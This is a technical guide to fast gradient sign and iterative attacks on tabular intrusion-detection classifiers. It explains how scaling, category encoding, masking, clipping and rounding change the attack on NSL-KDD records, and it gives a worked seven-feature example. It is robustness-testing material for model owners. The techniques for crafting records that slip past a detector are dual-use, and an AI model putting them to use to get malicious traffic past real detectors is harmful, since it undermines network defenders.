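# Gradient-sign attacks on tabular and intrusion-detection classifiers

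## The gradient-sign method and the records it is applied to

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input so that a machine-learning classifier becomes more likely to mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) devised it for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Network security researchers later adopted it to test intrusion detectors, classifiers that receive a summary of a network connection and label it as normal or as an attack. The tester owns the model or has permission to test it, alters a set of these records, and counts the new mistakes. Each record is a row of a table. Unlike pixels, its columns can hold different kinds of values, such as a byte count, a yes-or-no answer or the name of a protocol, so a small change means something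 different in each.

### The step

A classifier of this kind takes the n numerical features x of one record and returns a probability for each class, such as 0.97 for "attack" and 0.03 for "normal". Its output also depends on parameters θ, which are set during training and stay fixed during the test. A loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as −log p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the record above is an attack, its loss is about 0.03, but the loss would be about 3.5 if the classifier had given "attack" a probability of only 0.03.

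Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. FGSM uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, with θ held still. That gradient is a list of n slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that feature rises. Backpropagation, the routine that training already relies on, delivers all of them in one pass. The altered record x' is then

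x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each slope into +1, −1 or, if the slope is zero, 0. The budget, ε, sets how far each feature moves, so features with slopes of 4 and 0.004 both move by ε.

The attack ignores the sizes of the slopes and keeps only their signs because it limits the largest change to any single feature (the max norm, or ℓ∞), but not how many features change. If the loss is roughly linear near x, the largest increase within that limit comes from moving every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

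In intrusion data, the effect of raising the loss for label y depends on the number of classes. With two classes, raising the loss on "attack" pushes the record towards "normal". With several attack classes, it may only turn one kind of attack into another, and the detector still raises an alarm. Kurakin and colleagues describe a targeted form that avoids this by choosing the class the record should end up in and stepping to lower the loss for that class. They also point out that none of these methods guarantees a misclassification.

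### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the method's success with a linear model, where the arithmetic is short. Let the score be w·x, each feature times its weight, summed. Move every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Since a weight times its own sign is its absolute value, the new score is

w·x' = w·x + ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the average absolute weight is m, the score moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of features n even though no feature moves by more than ε. With an average absolute weight of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by 0.5 when there are 100 features and by 50 when there are 10,000.

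Random noise of the same size moves the score far less than the sign step, because the effects of the individual feature changes mostly cancel out. Its expected effect on the score is zero. In the 100-feature example with equal weights, a typical random pattern of plus and minus 0.01 moves the score by about 0.05, a tenth as much as the sign step. Random noise at the same ε is therefore a useful control in any test of this kind.

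For logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the limit ε raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after a step of ε = 0.25, with pixels running from 0 to 1. For deep networks, FGSM is only an approximation because it treats a curved loss as linear, but it was still effective. A deep network trained on the full set of handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

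The claim that deep networks fail because they are too linear is less settled. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by computing where a network's output is exactly linear, and found that the path from a clean image to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear regions. It also found more crossings along FGSM directions than along random ones, which fits poorly with the original explanation. The attack still works, but the finding weakens any claim that one straight step finds the worst case. A logistic regression that withstands FGSM will withstand any perturbation within the same budget, but a deep network may withstand FGSM only because its loss is curved, and another perturbation within that budget might still succeed.

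An image in the standard set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, and the intrusion records described below have 41 features. By the formula, at the same ε and average weight, the step moves a linear score about a nineteenth as far on an intrusion record as on an image. A damaging step on a record with so few features needs larger weights or a larger ε.

### Many small steps

The usual remedy for a curved loss is to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the sign step with a small step size α, starting from the clean input. After every step it cuts each value back so that the total change to any feature never exceeds ε:

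xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses the same update but generalizes the cutting back to a projection onto whatever set of alterations the tester allows. It usually starts from a random point inside that set, and a tester can run it from many starting points and keep the worst result for the classifier.

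Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from two image sets, where a pixel can take any value between 0 and 1, so it may not carry over to records with yes-or-no columns. The result is still a good reason to treat FGSM as a weaker test than PGD.

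### Evasion and what the tester knows

All of these are evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates the input to get past a trained, fixed model. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, in which the manipulation happens at training time. Researchers began using gradients to study evasion slightly before FGSM. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, proposed this as a way for designers to see how a classifier performs under attack before they settle on a model.

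Evading an intrusion detector means getting it to classify an attack as normal traffic. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) therefore alters only malicious records. Altering normal records until they set off alarms tests for a different failure, false alarms, and a single accuracy figure over both kinds of record mixes the two failures.

FGSM uses the model's gradient, so a tester needs access to the model to compute it. Kurakin and colleagues define this white-box assumption as full knowledge of the architecture and parameter values. A black-box tester has only the model's outputs, but can still attack it by training a substitute model, altering inputs to fool the substitute, and passing them to the real target. This can work because inputs that fool one model often fool another, a property known as transferability.

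The gradient-sign method also can't be applied directly to decision trees and random forests, which are common on tabular data, even when the tester has the whole model. Their output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so there is no useful gradient to follow. *Wild Patterns* describes two alternatives, which are to use a more complex attack or to run the ordinary gradient attack on a differentiable substitute model. With a substitute, the test measures how well alterations transfer to the forest, so apparent robustness may only mean that the substitute was a poor match.

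### The intrusion record

Rigaki and Elragal extended the method from images to intrusion data in 2017. Rigaki described the work in a thesis, *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers*, and the two also contributed it to a NATO workshop in Prague that October. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), they used a substitute neural network to alter records from the NSL-KDD data set, then tested them on other types of classifier, which lost some accuracy. Much of the later research has used the same data set.

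NSL-KDD comes from a 1998 exercise in which a United States defence programme simulated the traffic of an Air Force network and added attacks. Stolfo and colleagues turned seven weeks of that traffic into about five million connection records for a 1999 competition. Each record summarises one connection in 41 features and is labelled as either normal or a specific attack. The attacks fall into four families: denial of service, probing, break-ins from outside, and ordinary users gaining administrator rights.

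In 2009, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues showed in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They ran 21 trained classifiers over the full training and test sets, removed the duplicates, and drew a new sample that favours records on which the classifiers disagreed or failed. The resulting data set, NSL-KDD, has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records. Records that all 21 classifiers got right fell from 83% of the distinct test records to 47% of the NSL-KDD test records. Because the sample was deliberately made harder, a detection rate on NSL-KDD does not estimate how many attacks a detector would catch on a network.

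Basic features describe the connection itself, while content features, such as the number of failed logins, come from the data it carried. Each record also includes traffic features, which describe neighbouring connections, such as how many went to the same host in the past two seconds or what share of those ended in a certain error. The ranges below come from the copy listed on Hugging Face's *NSL KDD* page.

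| Feature | Group | What it holds | Type | Values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| duration | basic | length in seconds | whole number | 0 to about 42,900 |
| protocol_type | basic | TCP, UDP or ICMP | categorical | 3 categories |
| service | basic | service at the destination, e.g. HTTP | categorical | 70 categories |
| flag | basic | how the connection ended | categorical | 11 categories |
| src_bytes | basic | bytes sent by the source | whole number | 0 to about 1.38 billion |
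| land | basic | same host and port at both ends? | binary | 0 or 1 |
| num_failed_logins | content | failed login attempts | whole number | 0 to 5 |
| logged_in | content | successful login? | binary | 0 or 1 |
| count | traffic | recent connections to the same host | whole number | 0 to 511 |
| serror_rate | traffic | share of those with a connection-opening error | fraction | 0 to 1 |

The original documentation describes su_attempted, which records an attempt to switch to the administrator account, as a yes-or-no feature, yet it reaches 2 in the hosted copy. The column num_outbound_cmds is 0 in every record, but an FGSM step will usually change it because a network's weights on a constant input are rarely exactly zero. Tavallaee and colleagues also deleted two test records that listed ICMP, a protocol, as their service, so the data contained a few impossible rows before any attack.

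NSL-KDD's creators also conceded that the data may not represent real networks well. The University of New Brunswick, which published the dataset, repeats this caveat on a page that currently offers no download. NSL-KDD is useful for comparing methods on the same data, but it is poor evidence about a network running today.

### How small is small?

For images, Goodfellow and colleagues based their choice of ε on what the pixel values represent. A digital image often stores each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range from black to white. If every pixel changes by less than that, a classifier should give the same answer. Their best-known demonstration, on a large photograph classifier, used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of that encoding. The much larger step of 0.25 on handwritten digits needed a separate justification, which was that those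 pixels mean little more than "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits.

That argument requires a single precision, which a table doesn't have. The smallest possible change to src_bytes is one byte, less than a billionth of the column's range. For num_failed_logins it is one attempt, a fifth of the range, and for land it is the whole range. The service column has no smallest change, since nothing lies between HTTP and FTP. A tester also can't judge by eye whether a connection record looks slightly off. Yet FGSM applies one ε to every column, so the size of the change it represents in each column depends on how the tester converted the columns to numbers.

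## Encoding and scaling the features before the attack

No single ε suits every column of the raw records. The first record in the NSL-KDD copy on Hugging Face is a file-transfer connection with 491 source bytes and a connection-opening error rate of 0. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the byte count by a negligible tenth of a byte, but changes the error rate by a tenth of its range. With ε = 100, the change in bytes is plausible, but the error rate becomes 100 or −100, outside its valid range of 0 to 1.

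Testers rescale the columns to comparable ranges before the attack. Neural networks usually need this rescaling for training anyway. The protocol, service and flag columns hold names, so testers must also convert them to numbers.

### What a scaled step is worth in raw units

The common scalers subtract a constant m from each value x of a feature and divide by a positive constant s:

z = (x − m) / s

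The classifier reads z. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw value is the slope with respect to the scaled value divided by s:

∂J/∂x = (1/s) · ∂J/∂z

Dividing by a positive number leaves the sign alone, and FGSM uses only the sign, so for a given trained model it picks the same direction in either set of units. To see how far the raw value moves, convert z + ε back:

x' = s · (z + ε) + m = x + ε · s

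When a feature x is scaled to (x − m)/s, the constant m cancels out of any change, so a step of ε on the scaled feature is a step of ε·s on the raw one. A single ε on scaled records therefore sets a separate raw perturbation budget for each column, and the scaler fixes the ratios between those budgets.

Min-max scaling sets m to the column's minimum and s to its range, so ε is a fraction of the range. Z-score scaling sets m to the mean and s to the standard deviation, so ε is a number of standard deviations. Neither works on a constant column such as num_outbound_cmds, because s is zero. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks on eleven tabular data sets and removes constant columns before scaling.

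*An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2018) used z-scores on NSL-KDD so that the distance between two records would not depend on the scales of the features. Min-max scaling has the same advantage. Switching from bytes to kilobytes, for example, divides a feature's range and standard deviation by the same factor as its values, so the output of either scaler stays the same. The argument therefore supports scaling in general, but it isn't a reason to choose z-scores over min-max scaling.

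Min-max and z-score scaling can give very different attacks. A column's standard deviation is at most half its range, so at the same ε a min-max step is always at least twice as large in raw units as a z-score step. The ratio is smallest when half the records are at each end of the range. For a yes-or-no column that is 1 in only one record out of a thousand, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and the min-max step is about 32 times as large.

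### Source bytes under three scalers

The gap is much wider for a heavy-tailed feature, where a few records have values far above the rest. Source bytes run from 0 to about 1.38 billion, so ε = 0.1 under min-max scaling is a change of about 138 million bytes. That is about 45,000 times the largest source-byte count in the sample rows that Hugging Face displays, which is 3,065. The same step changes the error rate by ten percentage points, which is large but believable.

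The hosted page gives no standard deviation, but the maximum implies a lower bound. If most of the 125,973 training records look like the sample rows, their mean is far below the maximum of 1.38 billion bytes. A single record at the maximum then makes the standard deviation at least about 1.38 billion divided by the square root of 125,973, or 3.9 million bytes. A z-score step of 0.1 is therefore at least about 390,000 bytes. That could be some 350 times smaller than the min-max step, but it is still more than a hundred times the largest count in the sample rows.

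Both scalers fail here because extreme records determine s. The *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) notes that when a column has outliers, scaling squeezes the ordinary values together and can disturb the learning algorithm. With min-max scaling, a connection of 3,065 bytes becomes 0.0000022, almost the same as a connection of zero bytes. FGSM then moves both to around 0.1, where there are few or no training records, so a mistake there mostly reflects how the network extrapolates.

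Some of the studies in that survey took logarithms of wide-ranging features to reduce their spread. Many connections send no bytes and zero has no logarithm, so the usual form adds 1 first. Followed by min-max scaling, with M as the maximum, it is

u = ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + M)

For M = 1.38 billion, the denominator is about 21. A step of 0.1 in u adds 2.1 to the logarithm, which multiplies 1 + x by about 8.2. The example record goes from 491 bytes to about 4,000, or down to about 59. The logarithm always rises with x, so the direction of the step is again the same, but the change in bytes now depends on the starting value. An upward step adds about seven bytes to a connection with no source bytes and more than seven million to one with a million.

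Here is the example record after an upward step of ε = 0.1 on each of three features. The z-score limits for the last two rows come from the half-range rule.

| Feature and starting value | Min-max | Z-score | Log, then min-max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| source bytes, 491 | about 138 million | at least 390,000 | about 4,000 |
| recent connections to same host, 2 | about 53 | at most 28 | about 4.6 |
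| connection-opening error rate, 0 | 0.1 | at most 0.05 | 0.1 (log not needed) |

An eightfold change in traffic is still large, but it keeps the record within the range of sizes that ordinary connections have. The log version also produces a different classifier, because the network learns from the transformed column. A tester who receives a trained model can't replace its scaler without retraining the model, but can give each feature its own ε, chosen so that ε·s is a sensible change in the raw feature.

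### Turning names into numbers

Label encoding gives each category an integer. *Intrusion Detection using Spatial-Temporal features based on Riemannian Manifold* (2021) describes this for NSL-KDD, with TCP as 1, UDP as 2 and ICMP as 3, and then applies min-max scaling, which turns the codes into 0, 0.5 and 1. A gradient step of 0.1 from TCP towards UDP produces a value a fifth of the way between them, which doesn't correspond to any protocol.

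The codes also create an order. On this scale UDP lies between TCP and ICMP, and ICMP is twice as far from TCP as UDP is. If the codes for UDP and ICMP were swapped, the same upward step from TCP would lead towards ICMP instead, even though the traffic is the same. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used integer codes for protocol on the grounds that they preserve its power to tell attacks apart. The codes do keep the three protocols distinct, but a gradient attack also uses the distances between the codes, which are arbitrary.

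The same study label-encoded the flow ID, which identifies an individual connection. Increasing the encoded value moves it towards connections that happened to receive higher numbers. If this changes the classifier's output, the tester learns that the classifier relies on an identifier. This is useful to know but reveals little about how the classifier handles disguised attacks.

The arbitrary order does more damage in columns with more categories, because min-max scaling puts their codes closer together. NSL-KDD has 70 services, so neighbouring codes are 1/69, or about 0.014, apart. A step of ε = 0.1 passes almost seven of them, and rounding to the nearest code then gives a different service. If the codes follow alphabetical order, the new service depends on spelling. The same step on protocol, which has fewer categories, rounds back to TCP.

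One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. TCP becomes (1, 0, 0), UDP (0, 1, 0) and ICMP (0, 0, 1), so any two protocols are equally far apart and the encoding doesn't put them in order. *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework* (2021) uses one-hot encoding for NSL-KDD because a model may learn the false order in integer codes and perform worse.

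A gradient step still doesn't produce a valid category. With ε = 0.1, FGSM might turn (1, 0, 0), the encoding of TCP, into (0.9, 0.1, −0.1), which doesn't represent TCP, UDP or ICMP. Switching to UDP requires changing two columns by 1 each. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that switching a category requires a large, fixed distance, while a much smaller numerical change may fool the model just as well. An attack with one budget for both must either almost rule out category changes or allow numerical changes that are far too large.

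When ε is below 0.5, FGSM cannot change the category that a one-hot feature decodes to. After the step, the column that started at 1 is still above 0.5 and every column that started at 0 is still below 0.5, so picking the largest value always recovers the original category. The fractional values can still make the network misclassify the row, so a test may count successes that disappear after decoding.

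One-hot encoding could affect a large part of the result. In NSL-KDD, it replaces the protocol, service and flag columns with 84 binary columns, one for each of the 3 protocols, 70 services and 11 flags. This increases the number of features from 41 to 122. More than two thirds of the inputs that FGSM changes then encode categories, and changing any of them can shift the classifier's score just as changing a byte count can.

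The simplest remedy is to leave these columns out of the attack step, while the classifier still reads them. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) treats protocol, service and flag as unchangeable because altering them would stop the underlying traffic from working. A tester who does this should restrict the random-noise control to the same features as the attack, or the noise will be able to change features that the attack can't.

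### Which records set the scale

The constants m and s should come from the training records alone. *Deteccion de intrusiones en redes mediante algoritmos de aprendizaje automatico* (2025), a comparison of learning algorithms on NSL-KDD, takes its minimum and maximum from the training set, and Raj and colleagues do the same for their mean and standard deviation. The test set represents traffic that is new to the detector, so using its values to set the scale leaks some information about that traffic into training.

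Another reason to keep the scaler fixed during an attack test is that the network's weights only make sense in the units it was trained on. If the tester refits the scaler to the altered records, every column gets a new zero point and a new unit, so the network receives different inputs even for features the attack did not change. Refitting a z-score scaler this way would also cancel the attack on any column where all records moved in the same direction, because the mean would move with them.

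The value of s can differ a lot between samples. SCI2S's *KDD Cup 1999 data set* lists 494,020 records from the older competition data behind NSL-KDD, and source bytes there peak at about 693 million, half the NSL-KDD maximum. With min-max scaling, ε = 0.1 is then about 69 million bytes in the older sample and 138 million in NSL-KDD. The maximum connection length is higher in the older sample, at 58,329 seconds compared with about 42,900 in NSL-KDD, so the same ε is a bigger step in the older data.

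New data can also contain values outside the range of the training data used to fit the scaler. The 1.38-billion-byte record would scale to about 2 with a scaler fitted to the older sample, even before any attack. This matters when the tester clips altered values to between 0 and 1. The *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* notes that the range may be unknown when data arrive as a stream.

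The Hugging Face copy of the data has 151,165 rows, exactly the size of the training file plus the 25,192-record extract published alongside it, so it seems to contain a fifth of the training records twice. The duplicates don't affect a feature's minimum or maximum, but they can shift its mean and standard deviation. Anyone who computes z-scores from this copy should remove them first.

### The same ε in two studies

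Recent work uses both scalers. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) applied min-max scaling before running FGSM and seven other attacks against intrusion detectors, while Raj and colleagues used z-scores. The ε values from min-max and z-score studies can't be compared directly. He and colleagues tested budgets up to ε = 1 on min-max data, where a budget of 1 lets an attack move any numerical feature anywhere within its observed range. On z-scored data, the same budget allows a change of one standard deviation.

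It is easy to confuse a step measured in standard deviations with one measured as a fraction of the feature range. Raj and colleagues describe ε = 0.01 as 1% of the normalized feature range, but they use z-scores, which have no fixed range, so their step is 0.01 standard deviations. A feature's standard deviation is at most half its range, so this step is at most 0.5% of any feature's range in the training data, and far less for a heavy-tailed feature. Their smallest attack was therefore weaker than the description suggests, which makes any large loss of accuracy at that ε more striking.

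The mismatch also complicates comparisons between intrusion records and images. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) ran FGSM with ε up to 0.1 on both handwritten digits and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a newer intrusion data set. At ε = 0.1, their network with one hidden layer still detected 70% of the attacks in the intrusion data, while the equivalent digit network's accuracy fell from 88% to 35%. They attribute the resilience of shallow intrusion models to the smaller number of input features, 78 compared with 784 pixels for the digits.

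That may be part of the explanation, but the scaling suggests another. After standardisation, the intrusion features still spanned roughly −1,000 to 1,000. For a feature that reaches 1,000, a step of 0.1 is no more than a hundredth of a percent of the range, whereas pixels have a narrow, fixed range. The intrusion models may therefore have faced a much smaller attack. The scaling casts less doubt on the study's main finding, that deeper intrusion networks lose more accuracy than shallow ones, because all of those networks used data from the same scaler.

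Some researchers prefer to measure every change in standard deviations, whichever scaler the model uses. *CaFA* (2025), which presents an attack on neural classifiers for tabular data, argues for this because features have different ranges and the same numerical change can take an attacker more effort in one column than in another. The "sensitivity" score that He and colleagues report likewise divides each feature's change by its standard deviation and adds up the results. Such a score makes a huge min-max step easy to spot, since 138 million source bytes could be as much as 35 standard deviations. It is a less convincing measure of effort for this column, because a few enormous transfers inflate the standard deviation and make 390,000 extra bytes look like a small change.

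None of this measures how much the scaler alters an attack's success. That would take an experiment that varies only the scaler and keeps the data, architecture and ε the same. A brief search for such a study from 2025 or later found none. He et al. used min-max scaling throughout, so their benchmark does not show the scaler's effect.

For a fixed linear model with weights v per raw unit, FGSM shifts the score by ε times the sum of s·|v| over the features, where s is the divisor used to scale each feature. Every s is at least twice as large under min-max scaling as under z-score scaling, so at equal ε the min-max attack shifts the score at least twice as far. For a fixed deep network, the min-max budget permits every change that the z-score budget permits and more, so the worst case is at least as bad, although a single FGSM step may not find it.

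The experiment is still needed because real comparisons involve two trained networks. Min-max scaling leaves ordinary source-byte counts almost indistinguishable, so a network trained on that data may put little weight on them. Log scaling spreads the same counts out, so a network may learn to depend on them. The log scaler gives FGSM a far smaller step in that column but possibly a steeper slope to exploit. Which effect is larger could differ between data sets. Until someone measures this, a study that reports ε should also report s for every feature so that readers can calculate the raw changes.

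## Taking the step and clipping the result

Once the features are scaled and the categories encoded, the tester takes records that the detector correctly labels as attacks and puts each one through seven steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the original record, using the true label.
2. Take the sign of each slope.
3. Multiply the signs by a mask, a row of ones and zeros with a 0 for every feature that may not change.
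4. Multiply the result by ε and add it to the record.
5. Clip each value to its feature's range, so that anything below the minimum becomes the minimum and anything above the maximum becomes the maximum.
6. Restore the types. Convert the values back to raw units, round counts to whole numbers and yes-or-no features to 0 or 1, and in each one-hot group set the largest column to 1 and the rest to 0. Then scale the record again with the original scaler.
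7. Classify the restored record and compare its label with the one it had before.

FGSM itself consists of steps 1, 2 and 4. Image attacks also clip, but they seldom need a mask, and rounding a pixel to the nearest of 256 levels hardly changes it. On tabular data, steps 3, 5 and 6 can determine whether the attack succeeds.

The right mask depends on what a record must keep to remain an attack. Alatwi and Morisset's 2021 review, *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, describes IDSGAN, which generates altered NSL-KDD records and is meant to hold the functional features of each attack type fixed. These are the time-based features for denial of service and the content features for attacks that give an ordinary user administrator rights, so the mask can differ from one record to the next. The mask is also easy to get wrong. According to the review, IDSGAN altered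 two functional features, which undercuts the claim that it preserves the attacks.

Step 2 discards the sizes of the slopes, but a very small slope can still stop a feature from moving. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, multiplies the sign by the mask and by ε, adds the product to the record, and then applies the range limits. It leaves a feature unchanged if its slope is smaller than about a millionth. With a cross-entropy loss, a logistic regression that gives "attack" a probability of 0.9999999 has slopes that are a ten-millionth of its weights. Unless a weight exceeds 10, no feature moves, and the record counts as robust even though it was never altered. A tester can detect this by counting the records that came out unchanged.

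### A seven-column example

Take an invented detector with seven input columns, all scaled to between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results with a bias of 2.46, and reports an attack if the score is above zero. The same-service rate is the share of recent connections to the same host that used the same service. For the original record, leaving out the features at 0, the score is

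2 × 0.02 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2.46 = 0.50

so the detector catches it.

If the detector is a logistic regression, the slope of the loss for each feature is −(1 − p) · w, where w is the feature's weight and p is the probability of "attack". Here p is about 0.62 and the weight for source bytes is 2, so the slope for source bytes is about −0.38 × 2 = −0.76. Since 1 − p is positive, every slope has the opposite sign to its weight. FGSM therefore lowers features with positive weights, which count towards an attack, and raises features with negative weights. With ε = 0.1 and no mask, the record changes as follows.

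| Feature | Weight | Original | After the step | Clipped | Restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| source bytes | 2 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| same-service rate | −3 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| error rate | 4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| logged in | −2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| TCP | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| UDP | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| ICMP | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.50** | **−0.85** | **0.06** | **0.46** |
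| **Result** | | detected | missed | detected | detected |

The absolute weights add up to 13.5, so the unclipped step lowers the score by 1.35 and the detector misses the record. But that record has a negative number of source bytes and a same-service rate of 110%. Merzouk and colleagues looked for this kind of fault in an audit of unclipped examples. Clipping shrinks the drop in score by 0.91, to 0.44. Most of the remaining drop comes from a login flag of 0.1 and a protocol encoded as 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP. Restoring the types, so that the flag is 0 or 1 and the protocol is a single value, leaves only the 0.04 from source bytes.

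FGSM is exact for a linear detector, even after clipping. The clipped score of 0.06 is therefore the lowest possible for a record whose features all stay between 0 and 1 and within 0.1 of their original values.

Changing only logged-in from 0 to 1 in the original record lowers the score by 2, to −1.50, and the detector misses the record by a wide margin. Switching the protocol from TCP to UDP instead also lowers the score by 2, because the record loses the +1 for TCP and gains the −1 for UDP. FGSM with rounding finds neither change, because a step of 0.1 rounds back to the original value. So unclipped FGSM overstates this detector's weakness, and FGSM with rounding fails to show that a single discrete change can evade it.

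The login change is ten times as large as ε, so it doesn't contradict the result at ε = 0.1. The change needs its own budget, such as a limit on how many discrete features may change. It also won't make sense for every attack, because password guessing can end in a successful login but a port scan doesn't log in anywhere.

Raising ε is a poor substitute for trying the change directly. The clipped score drops below zero once ε passes 0.115, entirely because of the fractional login and protocol values, while the restored score stays at 0.46 for every ε from 0.02 up to 0.5. Just above 0.5, logged-in rounds to 1 and the protocol simultaneously becomes UDP, and the restored score drops to −3.54. The drop occurs there because of the rounding rule, so its position gives no information about the detector.

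With many categories, a step above 0.5 also produces ties. If the current service has a negative slope and 30 other services have positive slopes, all 30 columns rise to the same value, and picking the largest no longer identifies a single service. The sizes of the slopes could have broken the tie, but step 2 discarded them.

### What the order changes

The order of steps 6 and 7 matters most. In the example, classifying the record before restoring its types would turn a detected record into a missed one at any ε between 0.115 and 0.5.

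For FGSM, the mask has the same effect whether the tester applies it before or after taking the sign. The order does matter if the tester limits the Euclidean length of the whole alteration, an option in some libraries. Masking the gradient first lets the free features share the full length. If the tester masks at the end instead, the changes to the fixed features are removed after they have counted toward the length, so the attack is weaker than the limit allows.

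When features are scaled to between 0 and 1 and ε is below 0.5, masking can replace some of the rounding. In yes-or-no and one-hot columns, rounding then only undoes the attack's changes, which a mask would have prevented. With FGSM, masking and rounding these columns produce the same record, even for a deep network, because FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original record. With PGD, the results can differ because after the first step it computes gradients at a record with fractional categories and uses them to adjust the byte counts and rates. Those adjustments may no longer work once the tester restores the categories, so it is better to mask the yes-or-no and one-hot columns from the start.

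Rounding after every small step of PGD can stop the attack completely. If each step moves a yes-or-no feature by 0.025, rounding returns it to its starting value every time. Clipping doesn't cause this problem and belongs inside the loop.

Rounding can also push a change over the budget. The number of failed logins in NSL-KDD runs from 0 to 5, so with min-max scaling a step of ε = 0.15 is 0.75 of an attempt. A record with two failed logins goes to 2.75 and rounds to 3, a change of 0.2 on the scaled feature. To stay strictly within the budget, a tester can round towards the original value instead, which here leaves the count at 2. Neither kind of rounding repairs broken relations between features, such as a total that no longer matches its parts.

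### The range and the ε-box

Step 5 clips to the feature's range, which is the same for every record. PGD also projects onto the ε-box, which for each feature is the interval from x − ε to x + ε, where x is the record's own starting value. Captum also calls this projection Clip, so the two operations are easy to confuse. In the example, the range for source bytes is 0 to 1 and the ε-box is −0.08 to 0.12, so an attack that stays within both can only use values from 0 to 0.12.

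A single FGSM step moves no feature by more than ε, so the result stays inside the ε-box and only needs clipping to the valid feature range. In an iterative attack, the result must be projected back into the ε-box and clipped to the valid range after every step. Raj and colleagues, for instance, ran PGD for 40 steps of ε/4. Without the projection, a feature could move by as much as 10ε, which is one standard deviation at their largest budget of 0.1.

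If a feature's original value lies inside its valid range, the range and the ε-box overlap, and the order in which they are applied doesn't matter. The order can matter when a test record goes beyond the training data, such as one whose source bytes scale to 2. With ε = 0.1, the ε-box runs from 1.9 to 2.1, and clipping to the range moves the value to 1, ten times the permitted change, whatever the gradient's sign. Projecting back onto the ε-box afterwards returns the value to 1.9, which is outside the range. Before the attack, the tester has to either set the upper limit from the feature's physical maximum or exclude such records and report how many there were.

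### Why clipping costs more on a table

A feature at 0 can only rise and a feature at 1 can only fall, while a feature between them can move either way. If the slopes are equally likely to be positive or negative, clipping cancels about half of the moves that start at 0 or 1. In the example, six of the seven features start at 0 or 1, and three of those six do not move.

Few pixels in an ordinary photograph are pure black or pure white, so clipping removes little of a small step there. Images of handwritten digits are closer to tables because most of each image is blank background, but with 784 pixels, hundreds of moves remain even if clipping removes half. In a one-hot encoded NSL-KDD record, 84 of the 122 columns start at 0 or 1 by construction, and rates and counts often start at 0 too. Step 6 then removes any moves that remain in the 84 category columns.

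The figure of one half is only a rule of thumb. If a detector catches an attack because a feature has an extreme value, the evasive move brings that value back into the range, so clipping doesn't block it. In the example, lowering an error rate from 1 to 0.9 would take 0.4 off the score, but the record's error rate is already 0 and can't be lowered. Clipping could therefore remove far fewer moves from one type of attack than from another, and a tester can measure this by counting the lost moves for each type.

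With z-scores, each feature has its own limits instead of 0 and 1, which the tester finds by scaling the feature's raw minimum and maximum. A yes-or-no feature that is 1 in one record out of a thousand has limits of about −0.03 and 31.6, and nearly every record is at the lower limit. Clipping that feature to between 0 and 1 would change almost every record, even without an attack step.

### Settings in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

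The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a widely used Python library for these attacks. Its developers first intended it mainly for image recognition, but its home page now lists tables among the supported data types. The tester wraps the trained model in a classifier object, creates the attack, and calls a function that returns the altered records. The settings that affect steps 3 to 5 are spread across the classifier object, the attack, and the function call.

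| Setting | Where the tester sets it | If left alone | For a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eps | attack | 0.3 | a single step size, or an array of step sizes |
| clip_values | classifier wrapper | no limits | one pair of limits for all features, or arrays with one limit per feature |
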